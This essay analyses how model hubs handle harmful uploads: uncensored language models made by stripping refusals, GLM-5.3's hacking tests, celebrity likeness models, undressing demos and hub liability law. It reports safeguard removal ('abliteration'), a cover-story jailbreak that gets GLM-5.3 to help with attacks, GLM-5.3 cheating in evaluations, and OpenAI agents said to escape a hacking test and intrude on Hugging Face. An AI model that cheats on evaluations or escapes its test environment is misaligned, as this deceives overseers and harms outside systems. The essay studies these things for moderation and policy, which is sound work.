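This is more than Hugging Face's annual revenue. But spending one minute on each page would cost about $2.8 million, and a minute is enough to notice that a model's title advertises pornography of a named actress. Software could do much of this work more cheaply by searching for telltale words, as 10a Labs did to find uncensored models. Hugging Face could then reserve thorough tests for popular models and those with suspicious descriptions.

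Uploaders who disagree with a decision by Hugging Face can email a complaint, which the company promises to review but sets no deadline for. ConductAtlas reports that uploaders can also go to a certified body that settles disputes out of court.

GitHub's experience suggests that hubs need lawyers as well as moderators to review content well. In 2020 the US recording industry's trade body asked GitHub to remove youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos. GitHub complied, then restored the program after taking legal advice, and set up a $1 million fund to help developers contest similar demands. Smaller hubs probably couldn't afford to do the same.

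### Singing models of Xi and Biden

In 2023 Hugging Face removed two models that could apparently make China's president, Xi Jinping, sing. One had his name in its title, and the other was called "WinnieThePoohSVC_sovits4", after a cartoon bear that Chinese internet users have compared to him. 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* that similar models of Joe Biden, then the US president, stayed on the site.

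A co-founder of Hugging Face gave two reasons for removing one of the Xi models. The first was that impersonating someone without their consent broke the site's terms. That reason should have applied to the Biden model too, unless Biden had consented to it.

The second was that the uploader had used the model for political purposes, which the licence of the underlying voice software prohibited. This could explain the different treatment only if the Biden models were built on other software. And if moderators enforced every licence condition, a software developer could decide what political satire other people may publish. Hugging Face lets uploaders choose any licence that has ever appeared on the site, and some have very broad terms. The licence for Falcon 180B, a language model from Abu Dhabi, prohibits using the model to harm "living beings in any way".

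The evidence doesn't settle whether Hugging Face removed the models to please the Chinese government, as some people may suspect because the removals came to light weeks after it confirmed that China had blocked its site. Hugging Face published a partly redacted takedown request for one model, and Gorwa and Veale could not tell whether it came from the software's owner, a government or someone else. They found no request for the other.

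GitHub handled a similar demand differently. In 2021 it received a request to remove programs that imitated Xi's speech, on the grounds that they broke Chinese law. Many remained available in Europe, so GitHub apparently refused to remove them worldwide.

### The GLM-5.3 model sold as a hacking tool

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 uploaded by a user called Audnai, who had described it in the title as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Abliteration is a method of removing a model's tendency to refuse. This was an easy case under the written rules because the user gave the model's purpose in the title.

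Stokel-Walker found in November that many similar models were still available, among the thousands of uncensored models on the site. Audnai still offered another GLM-5.3 model with the same title minus the words "for offensive cyber". It reportedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in Audnai's own tests. Visitors had to accept conditions before downloading it.

If Hugging Face objected only to a model's stated purpose, an uploader could comply by editing the title. That objection also wouldn't explain all of its decisions, because Hugging Face also left up another user's version of GLM-5.3 that was described as "built for offensive cybersecurity". Its makers claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware and programs that record what people type. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one such model and not others.

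There may be an innocent explanation. Perhaps nobody had reported the other models, or moderators accepted that "offensive" security includes legitimate work, such as breaking into a client's systems to find weaknesses. Neither possibility would explain why the company hasn't published a clearer rule. ConductAtlas, which checks the policy regularly, had recorded no change to it by 21 October.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops Heretic, a tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that abliteration merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks distributing altered models to everyone is different.

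Removing altered versions of GLM-5.3 may make less difference than usual, because an attacker who knows a few simple tricks can usually get past the original model's safeguards. Removal would mainly hinder people who don't know those tricks. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could write a working exploit for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, so a novice with an uncensored copy could keep trying until one worked.

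## Uncensored language models: supply, copying and use

When Hugging Face removes an uncensored model, other accounts on the site often still have copies. How much this matters depends on how easily people can find the copies and how much more harm they can do with an uncensored model than with the original developer's version. Researchers have counted uncensored models in some detail but know much less about what people do with them.

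### Counting the models

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used 55 search terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and also checked every upload by 15 prolific makers. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 results. It rejected about 30% as irrelevant and divided the rest into 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merged models and 178 malicious datasets.

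Before November 2025, people made about 89 original uncensored models a month. Over the next four and a half months, they made about 338 a month. 10a Labs attributes the increase to Philipp Emanuel Weidmann's tool Heretic, which turned uncensoring a model from a job for specialists into a single command. In November, people used it to make 132 models, more than half of that month's total.

Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, so its error rate is unknown. The search also favours models whose makers advertise them as uncensored, and it covers only one hub. The count of 1,643 applications includes only public code on GitHub, so it misses code that criminals keep private, and it may include harmless projects with alarming descriptions. If GPT-5 had wrongly classed 5% of the non-malicious applications as malicious, about 65 of the 411 malicious classifications would be wrong.

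### What a removal leaves behind

There are 2.4 repackaged copies for every original (8,164 ÷ 3,471), so if Hugging Face removes one original, an average of 2.4 copies remain. This figure is a ratio of two totals because 10a Labs did not follow each model separately, and popular makers raise the average. Other accounts had repackaged the 192 originals from one maker, huihui-ai, about 1,800 times, or more than nine times each on average. The ratio for all other makers' models is 1.9, and some obscure models may have no copies.

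Repackaging is much more concentrated than production. At least 1,055 accounts have made uncensored models, and 61% of those accounts have published only one. But three accounts produced 52% of the repackaged copies: mradermacher (2,905), Triangle104 (936) and RichardErkhov (364). The table shows what Hugging Face could have achieved by acting on each group, assuming nobody re-uploaded anything.

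| What Hugging Face removes | Files removed | Files left |
|---|---|---|
| Every original | 3,471 (30%) | 8,164 copies |
| Every copy from the three accounts | 4,205 (36%) | 3,471 originals and 3,959 copies |
| Both | 7,676 (66%) | 3,959 copies, or 1.1 per original |

Dealing with three accounts would remove more files than dealing with over a thousand, but it would leave every original available for somebody else to repackage. Doing both would still leave about one copy per model, so Hugging Face would also have to look for copies from smaller accounts.

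A model hub should probably remove individual files rather than ban accounts. The account RichardErkhov has converted more than 26,000 models, and banning it would remove about 70 other models for each uncensored one.

Hugging Face also can't remove copies from other sites. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, by Zilong Lin and colleagues, found that a third of the uncensored models it identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms. Dolphin, a family of uncensored models, powers 30% of the applications 10a Labs found, mainly because the Ollama registry makes it available by default.

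Developers were creating about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and at least 140 a month by late 2025. The increase began before Heretic came out, at about the time Ollama matured. 10a Labs concludes that developers respond more to how easily they can install a model than to how many models exist. Its only evidence is the timing, and programmers were building more AI applications of every kind at the time. But if 10a Labs is right, removing Dolphin from one registry could do more to limit new applications than removing hundreds of obscure models from Hugging Face.

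### The disappearance of Triangle104

After 10a Labs collected its data, the profile and models of Triangle104, one of the three big repackagers, disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs doesn't say whether Hugging Face or the owner removed them.

It says that Triangle104's 936 models survive as copies elsewhere, but gives no measurement of this. The claim is plausible because Hugging Face still has 2.1 copies per original without Triangle104, and the models that one repackager chose were probably popular with others too. To confirm it, someone would have to look up each of the 936 models and count those with another copy in a convenient format.

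Other accounts could replace the missing files fairly quickly. mradermacher uploaded about 110 repackaged copies a month over the period, and at that rate, replacing all 936 would take more than eight months. But its process is partly automated, and it takes public requests, so the models people want most would probably come back first. RichardErkhov's 26,000 conversions also suggest that another 936 would not take much work.

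*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes an account called TheBloke, which made many popular compressed models, both ordinary and uncensored, and then became much less active. By September 2025, mradermacher was the largest supplier of uncensored models and the total was still growing. Nobody seems to have measured how long users had to wait for particular models between TheBloke's decline and mradermacher's rise.

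TheBloke's successors had no reason to expect a ban, though. If Hugging Face announced that it would remove repackaged copies of certain models and consistently did so, fewer people might volunteer to upload replacements.

### Why the counts differ

Three groups of researchers have counted uncensored models and reached quite different totals. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and "roleplay" and found 8,608 repositories, without separating originals from copies. Lin and colleagues started with 1,218 models they knew to be uncensored and a set of training datasets. They then used software to trace how models were related, for example by fine-tuning, and inferred which others lacked safeguards.

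| Study | Models covered | How it identified them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | Published January 2024 to March 2026 | Search terms, then sorting by GPT-5 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies |
| Sokhansanj | On Hugging Face by September 2025 | Search terms and filtering rules | 8,608 originals and copies |
| Lin and colleagues | A network of 17,104 related models | Family links to known models and datasets | 11,598 |

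Lin and colleagues' method can find uncensored models whose pages never mention censorship. They tested 84 randomly chosen models from their list of 11,598 and all were uncensored, so the method probably produces few false positives by their definition. But that definition is broader than the others and includes base models that never had safeguards to remove, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which people had downloaded more than 19 million times. A hub that treated every model on the list as a violation would remove some developers' original releases.

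Sokhansanj also tested whether the models behave as their names suggest. He gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified models. (10a Labs quotes 74.1%, from an earlier version of the study.) For requests for harmful instructions, such as how to design a phishing message, compliance rose from almost zero in the unmodified models to more than 75% in the modified ones.

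The test measured willingness more than ability. Partial answers counted as compliance, and a model can cheerfully give a would-be hacker useless code.

### Downloads and applications as evidence of misuse

Download counts can overstate or understate how many people use uncensored models. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of such models, compared with 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A program may download the same model every time it starts on a fresh cloud server, but someone who keeps a copy on a laptop can use it for years after one download. A company can download a model once and use it to serve thousands of customers. The counts also exclude downloads from other sites.

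It is unclear what share of downloads goes to repackaged copies. Sokhansanj found that 47.5% of the repositories were labelled as compressed but that these had only 10.1% of the downloads, which would suggest that counting files greatly exaggerates how much people rely on repackagers. But mradermacher alone, which mostly repackages models, had 21.5% of all downloads, so the labels must miss many compressed files.

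Applications are better evidence, because their developers have at least chosen a purpose for the model. Among 1,643 applications, 10a Labs found 257 cybersecurity tools and nine dedicated malware generators. One GitHub user maintains both a hacking assistant and a malware generator that run on a Dolphin model. Most of the applications have a tiny audience, however. Together they have about 11,600 stars, which are little more than bookmarks, for an average of seven each.

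Lin and colleagues looked beyond GitHub and found 52 web applications that use uncensored models, including services for writing malicious code and for erotic role-play. One, Muah.AI, reportedly has more than 14,000 active users, many of whom pay $19.99 a month. They also found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced users were teaching beginners to build cheap substitutes for criminal chatbots. This is good evidence that criminals want and use these models, but it doesn't show how many victims there were or how many crimes would have happened anyway.

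Lin and colleagues report that people use uncensored models to produce sexual role-play involving children. This is serious even if it leads to no further victim, so there is reason to remove models made for that purpose whether or not doing so reduces hacking.

### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

Most uncensored models are small. In 10a Labs' data, 41% have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that runs on an ordinary gaming computer. The dangerous ones may be a few much larger models, such as altered versions of GLM-5.3.

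*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) describes Anthropic's comparison of the original GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability. In one test, the models had to turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a complete working attack. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second test, they had to take full control of open-source programs, and succeeded in 4% and 6% of tasks respectively. GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, scored zero.

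An Anthropic researcher also let GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a bigger gap between GLM-5.3 and the best American models. On the Chrome test, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% and the best American result was 100%. CAISI's scores are much higher than Anthropic's because it takes the best of three attempts and gives credit for partial progress. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 to be about four months behind the best American models.

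Partial credit can make a model look more dangerous than it is. CAISI gave Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, a score of 32% on the same test. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, K3 failed in all 41 tasks to run code of the attacker's choice, the most severe outcome. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, succeeded in about 20. Anthropic's count of complete attacks is therefore the more worrying evidence about GLM-5.3, although Anthropic competes with Z.ai.

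The security company Irregular also tested GLM-5.3. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports successes in multistage attacks and violations of instructions in separate evaluations. Cheating can make a model's score overstate its hacking skill, so testers need to check how the model reached each answer.

### How much an uncensored copy adds

These tests measure what GLM-5.3 can do, but they don't measure what people gain when somebody removes its safeguards. The original model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. Anthropic made an altered version that refused only 2% to 12% and did no worse on science questions. This cost about $4,400, and Anthropic estimates that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. Other people put altered versions online within days of the model's release.

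But a simple cover story got the original GLM-5.3 to help with a simulated attack 64% of the time, so an altered copy mainly saves its user the trouble of lying and trying again. GLM-5.3 also needs data-centre hardware, and a criminal group that can afford to run it for long can probably afford $1,200 to alter it.

Altering GLM-5.2 for hacking brought even less benefit. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the original model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. CAISI also found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. If a hub removed every uncensored version of GLM-5.2 but kept the original, it would barely hinder hackers.

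Uncensored copies probably add the most risk when the original model has strong safeguards and its users have little skill. This describes many of the smaller models in Sokhansanj's test, which could help with a phishing message or a scam but are much less capable at hacking.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe lists what open-weight models can offer criminals, including help finding unknown flaws and the ability to run long romance and investment scams with little human supervision. He still doubts that denying attackers access to models is a sound strategy and thinks the debate should move beyond it.

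So far there is little public evidence of major attacks. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its weights became available. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and investigators may not be able to tell which model an attacker ran on a private server.

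*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's agents carried out the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face after escaping from a hacking test, so it isn't an example of such an attack either.

### Legitimate uses

Three-quarters of the applications in 10a Labs' count have no explicitly malicious purpose. General chatbots are the largest group, at 37% of the total, and document-processing tools make up another 16%. Some people want uncensored models for adult fiction, which is generally legal. Others may be tired of refusals when they work with court records or descriptions of violence. Security professionals can use an uncensored model to test a client's defences.

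*when guardrails go wrong* argues that the Hugging Face incident shows how open-weight models make defence easier. It does, but the incident provides little evidence about altered models, because Hugging Face used Z.ai's original. Defenders would need altered copies more if developers made the originals harder to misuse.

Lawful businesses use the same supply of uncensored models as criminals. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored model from Dolphin's creator, and other accounts repackaged it 73 times. 10a Labs found 77 GitHub projects that use this model or Venice's service, including at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals.

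Nobody has measured how much good and harm people do with these models, so nobody can calculate whether removing all of them would be worthwhile.

### What only the developer can do

A developer can act before anyone else has a copy of a model to alter. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to finish its safety work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners early access. Early access helps defenders only if they can find and fix flaws in time. Anthropic has kept Mythos Preview restricted for much longer, and Fasano and colleagues say defenders have used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

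A developer can also filter dangerous material out of a model's training data. This has a big advantage over refusal training, because stripping a model's refusals makes it willing to answer but doesn't teach it anything it never learned. Every repackaged copy has the same gaps in its knowledge, no matter how many accounts upload it or where.

Someone with enough money and skill could still train the model further on the material that was filtered out. Filtering has also had mixed results so far. Casper and colleagues report that it has substantially reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology, but that one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. They regard filtering for hacking as an open question because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A model with no knowledge of how attacks work would be of little use to a company trying to stop one.

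One filtering method that Casper and colleagues describe used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering mistakes are harder to fix than mistakes on a hub, where staff can restore a model they wrongly removed. A developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter removed too much or too little, and may then have to train the model again.

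## Image models of real people: bans, re-uploads and hosted demos

The effect of a hub's ban is easiest to see when many models disappear at once and somebody has kept a list of them. This happened in May 2025, when Civitai banned likeness models, which are add-ons that imitate one real person. A journalist could then search Hugging Face for the deleted models and count how many had been re-uploaded.

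### Likeness models before the ban

At the end of 2024, Hawkins and colleagues used Civitai's programming interface to collect the details of every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, nearly all of them for making realistic pictures of identifiable people. People had downloaded the tagged models 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022.

Their finding that 96% of the people depicted were women comes from a smaller sample. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in the name, excluded those with few downloads, and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. About 2,080 were likeness models. The larger collection looks similar, since 97 of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models depicted women.

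It is harder to say how many of these models people used to make fake nudes. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". Civitai's rules at the time prohibited sexual pictures of real people but not the models that could make them, so an uploader could comply by showing only non-sexual sample images. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues made no images, and download counts don't show what people did with the models.

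The figures of 20 photos and 15 minutes to make a likeness model come from uploaders' notes and online tutorials. The researchers did not test them, and some of the most popular models used about 200 photos. The 15-minute figure also assumes a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which most home computers lack.

### Pressure from payment companies

Civitai tried milder measures first. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that, after pressure from payment companies, the site stopped people earning money from content showing real people and made it harder to find. Ending the payments probably changed little, since likeness models had earned their makers only about $1,500 in tips in total, according to Hawkins and colleagues.

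On 22 May 2025 Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images of real people. Its announcement, *Policy Update* (2025), says the ban applies "regardless of context or rating" and that Civitai had to complete it that week to continue talks with "specialist payment partners". According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, the company also cited new AI regulations in the United States and Europe. The Take It Down Act had become law three days earlier, although it regulates images, not models.

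The ban was broad enough to cover two models of Vladimir Putin, which people might have wanted for satire. A payment company has little reason to care about such cases, because it loses hardly any money if a website bans too much.

Outside pressure determined the timing of the ban, so a sudden loss of interest in likeness models is unlikely to explain what happened next. This makes the ban a useful natural experiment, but it is far from perfect because Civitai gave users time to save copies and there is no similar hub without a ban to compare it with.

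### How many models came back

Wagner and Cetinic, who had studied Civitai's models in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), found that the site deleted at least 50,000 likeness models after the change. They gave 404 Media a list of these models with each one's name, old web address and cryptographic hash.

Civitai users had begun organising an archive on Discord, a chat service, earlier in May, when the company first hinted at changes. By July the group had hundreds of members, some of whom shared software for copying models to Hugging Face in batches. They gave the copies names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so visitors couldn't tell whom the models depicted or find them by searching for a celebrity. A separate website indexed the copies, and anyone who entered a model's old name there got a description, sample images and a link.

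404 Media's reporter looked up the deleted models on this website and found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, or about a tenth:

5,000 ÷ 50,000 = 10%

The true share could be higher or lower, because both numbers are minimums. If there were 10,000 re-uploads, the share would be 20%. If Civitai had deleted 75,000 models, it would be under 7%. The count also leaves out copies on other sites and any that the index didn't list, and the group was still adding more. But some of the missing models may be permanently lost because nobody backed them up.

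The share of models that returned may also differ from the share of use that returned. In Hawkins and colleagues' data, the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models made up 0.3% of the total but almost 10% of downloads. If the archivists saved popular models first, the tenth that came back may have accounted for much more than a tenth of earlier downloads. But the copies were harder to find than the originals, because users had to know about the index.

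The ban also affected future models. People uploaded almost 2,400 "Celebrity" models to Civitai in December 2024. At that rate, the site would have gained about 29,000 more in the year after the ban. Some makers presumably posted their models elsewhere or shared them privately, but they lost the site where most of their audience was.

Before the ban took effect, 404 Media predicted that it would "significantly hamper" the making of non-consensual AI pornography, at least temporarily. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing how many abusive images people made before and after the ban. The 10% figure can't be used to estimate displacement, because a person who loses one likeness model can train another or switch to a different kind of tool.

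*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that obstacles reduce harm even if some people get around them, based partly on a comparison of two image generators from 2022. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers behind filters, and the researchers know of no large-scale use of it to make fake nudes of particular people. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion four months later, and altered versions became effective tools for making such images. The two generators differed in other ways, so access may not fully explain the difference in misuse.

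Kamachee and colleagues expect the same pattern with video. They compared ten families of open-weight video models on Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's models. One family, Alibaba's Wan 2.x, accounted for 62% of the search results for sexual models. This concentration suggests that better safeguards in a few widely used models could make a large difference.

### How Hugging Face dealt with the re-uploads

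Hugging Face could probably have found many of the re-uploads by checking its files against the hashes in Wagner and Cetinic's list. The archive's own index let users search by hash. An uploader could evade the check by slightly changing each file, but would have had to do this for thousands of models already on the site.

The removals followed reports from journalists. Transformer found in July 2025 that the models were still available more than a week after 404 Media's article. A few accounts seemed to have uploaded much of the celebrity material, and one mentioned the archive project in its profile. After Transformer sent links to the models it had reviewed, Hugging Face removed some but banned none of the prolific uploaders. A spokesperson said staff were always working to identify violations and encouraged people to report any they knew of.

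One of the models Transformer found was for making sexual images with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. It had been on Hugging Face for almost five months, so its uploader had posted it before Civitai's ban. Hawkins and colleagues had also found almost 200 likeness models on Hugging Face in December 2024. Their count isn't comparable with 404 Media's 5,000, because their search excluded rarely downloaded models and would have missed any with a name like "Test model".

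Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that in June 2026 one user of the site offered more than a dozen likeness models for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress and a senior judge. The article doesn't say whether these models came from Civitai. Most of the uploaders from the previous year's investigation still had accounts, although Hugging Face had removed some or all of their content.

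The file names showed that the political models were for use with BigLust, an image model that people mainly use to make pornography. Hugging Face could have found these models by searching for "BigLust", without testing any of them.

People disagree about whether Hugging Face's rules cover likeness models with no stated sexual purpose. 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbids them. Hawkins and colleagues point to a ban on content "published without the explicit consent of the people represented", and think all the likeness models they found there probably break it. The answer depends on whether a file that can produce pictures of someone already represents that person. Hugging Face could settle this by adding a sentence to its policy. The BigLust models would break the rules on either reading.

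### Image editors that need only one photo

A ban on likeness models does not cover image editors that can undress the person in a single photo. Many of these editors run as hosted demos on Hugging Face. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) investigated these demos for the nonprofit AI Forensics.

They first looked for safeguards. On 25 June 2026 they collected up to 100 of the most-liked demos for each of 14 tasks, and had the language model GLM-5.2 read the source code of the nearly 500 that produce images or video. Only 3% of these, or about 15, had code that checked the results, and none checked the user's request or photo. GLM-5.2 may have misread some of the code, and a safeguard built into the underlying model might not appear in it.

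A demo without filters does little harm if its model can't make nudes, so the researchers tested the nine models behind the image-editing demos that Hugging Face ranked highest. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a woman and asked in plain words for a topless version. Seven models produced one. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, notes that ChatGPT and Gemini refuse such requests. Nine models are too few to represent every editor on the site, but they power the demos that visitors are most likely to see.

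Bouchaud and Semenzin also put up their own image-editing demos to learn what people ask for. The demos recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. Google's Gemma 4 model classified the requests, and the researchers checked a subset by hand. The numbers in the table are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages.

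| Type of request | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| To undress or sexualise the person in the photo | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Involving a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

Women were the targets of 95% of the requests to undress or sexualise someone. Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound for such demos, because they did not advertise theirs as sexual. But the figure could also be too high, because someone who gets an error message may reword the request and try again, and the researchers removed only duplicates. To protect privacy, they recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so they can't say how many people sent the 1,081 requests. People whom ChatGPT has refused also have more reason to try an unfamiliar demo than people who want a background removed, who have plenty of well-known tools.

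The researchers also couldn't tell how many of the 655 photos showed real people. Even if only a tenth did, people used these demos, which never worked, about 65 times in a week to try to make a fake nude or other sexual image of a real person.

Only 3.6% of the requests involved a recognisable person. Most likeness models in the earlier research depicted someone at least slightly famous, partly because the researchers had searched for a "Celebrity" tag, but also because a likeness model generally needs at least 20 photos. An image editor needs only one, so deleting every likeness model from Hugging Face would make a girl whose classmate has a single picture of her hardly any safer.

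Hugging Face also hosts written material about these tools. Bouchaud and Semenzin found users comparing undressing services by price and by how well they preserve the victim's face, and describe these comparisons as a shopping guide. Moderators could judge such pages just by reading them.

### Why a demo is easier to control than a download

When a demo runs on Hugging Face's servers, the company is in much the same position as X with Grok, because its systems handle the photo, the request and the result. It could also introduce a filter for every visitor at once.

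Visitors to a hosted demo can't switch off its filter, whereas people who download a model can. Few hosted demos check the images they generate, and most of those that do use the explicit-image filter that came with Stable Diffusion. Someone could copy a demo's public code and post a version without the filter, but Hugging Face could take down any copy hosted on its own site.

Responsibility for a hosted demo can be hard to assign. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Deepfake Tests Raise New Risks for AI Procurement* (2026) points out that the hub, the model's publisher, the demo's developer and the company that runs the model may all be different parties. If a demo sends photos to another company's server, Hugging Face may not be able to inspect the results, but it can still remove the demo.

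Hugging Face may not need platform-wide filtering, which it has reportedly called technically impossible. The nonprofit AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a demo can make non-consensual intimate images, in a 5 August 2026 update to its project web page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). It had run the prototype on Hugging Face's demos and found some that could. The prototype tests each demo by using it as a person would, so differences in the demos' code matter less.

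Such tests would probably be affordable. Suppose that 20,000 demos edit photos and that testing one costs 10 cents in computing time. Testing them all every week for a year would cost:

20,000 × $0.10 × 52 = $104,000

Staff would have to review disputed results, which would add to the cost. A developer could also recognise the test and hide what the demo does, as the makers of some nudify apps do with app store reviewers.

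Hugging Face could keep the rule fairly narrow by forbidding nudity in photo editors and still allowing it in other image generators, as long as they don't include likeness models. A nude made from an uploaded photo often depicts a real person who hasn't agreed to it, while one made from a written description usually depicts nobody in particular. Some adults could no longer edit nude photos of themselves on the site, but they could still run the model on their own computers.

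Abusers could still use those downloads too. But an ordinary phone or laptop can't run a large image editor, so closing the demos would mainly affect people without the equipment or skill to run one. Some of them would go to nudify websites instead.

### The response from Hugging Face and officials

AI Forensics shared its findings with Hugging Face before publishing them on 28 July 2026. Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted and said it was working on the problem.

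Officials reacted within days. France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal online content (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). The Commission said it was examining the findings (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*).

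In a letter of 30 July, published by the Joint Economic Committee, US Senator Hassan asked Hugging Face what checks it had made before an image-editing demo became public, how many demos it had since found that could make non-consensual intimate images, and how many it had removed. She also asked how someone can tell the company that a tool on its site was used to make such an image of them. Hugging Face had until 20 August to answer.

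## Laws that make model hubs responsible for what they host

Hugging Face has mostly dealt with harmful models under its own rules, often after a journalist or an official complained. The law has generally protected hubs from responsibility for what users upload. Australia and California have now written rules specifically for hubs, and the EU has banned some of the tools that hubs host, though these rules cover less than they may seem to.

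### Immunity for companies that host other people's files

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a company that stores information at a user's request isn't liable for illegal content until it knows about it, and it stays protected if it then acts quickly to remove or block the content. This protection plausibly covers model weights, because they are information that an uploader asks the hub to store. A model can probably count as illegal content, because the DSA's definition includes information that is unlawful because of the activity it relates to.

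A complaint can end the host's protection from liability by making it aware of illegal content, but only if a careful company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A complaint about a model whose title advertises pornography of a named actress would probably qualify. If the file is called "Test model", the complaint might not qualify because staff would have to run the model to find out whom it depicts, so vague titles may protect the hub as well as the uploader.

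The DSA also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users store. An EU country could order a hub to remove a particular model, but not to inspect every upload. The duty to manage systemic risks begins at 45 million EU users, and Hugging Face seems to be far below that, with about 18 million users worldwide.

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, even after the service learns of the harm. If a woman sued a hub for hosting a model that reproduces her likeness, the hub would argue that the uploader provided the model. That argument would probably succeed unless she could show that the hub helped create the model. But Section 230 doesn't block federal criminal prosecutions, so it wouldn't protect a hub that knowingly distributed child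 sexual abuse material.

Hosted demos are a harder case under both laws because the hub's computers produce the picture, using code from the demo's author and a photo from a visitor. A hub could call itself a neutral supplier of computing power. A victim could reply that the hub's machines made the picture, so the hub did more than store somebody else's information. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it shouldn't protect companies from liability for what their own AI systems generate. But a demo on Hugging Face usually belongs to a user, which makes it less clear whose AI system it is. Courts don't seem to have settled the question for model hubs.

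### Australia's definition of a model hub

Australia has the most detailed rules for hubs. eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) defines a "model distribution platform" as an internet service whose purposes include making machine learning models available and that lets users upload them. The standard applies to services anywhere in the world, to the extent that they serve people in Australia.

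The definition covers more than specialist sites. In May 2025 eSafety told GitHub that it was a model distribution platform and was probably breaking the rules. The regulator said copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that people had used to make CSAM, appeared to be available on the site. GitHub replied that it was built for sharing code. It blocks ordinary uploads above 100 mebibytes, which is far smaller than most models, and few users use its separate service for large files.

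eSafety was not persuaded. It answered that distributing models need only be *a* purpose of a service, not its main one, and that being "ill-suited" to large files is different from forbidding them. It also argued that code for using a model hosted elsewhere can count as part of a model. GitHub still disagreed in its next reply. It said that it couldn't detect misuse of models it didn't run, so it might be unable to enforce the policies that the standard requires.

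GitHub's last point is a reasonable objection to monitoring, but the standard requires less than that. A site can act on evidence that people are using a particular model to make CSAM without watching anyone run it. The broader reading of "model" is more worrying because it could extend a hub's duties to many ordinary programs that load a model from another site.

### What Australian law requires of hubs

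The duties cover child sexual exploitation material and "pro-terror" material, which includes instructions for terrorist acts. A hub's terms must require account holders to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that people will use their models to generate either. The terms must also let the hub restrict or delete a model that somebody has used this way.

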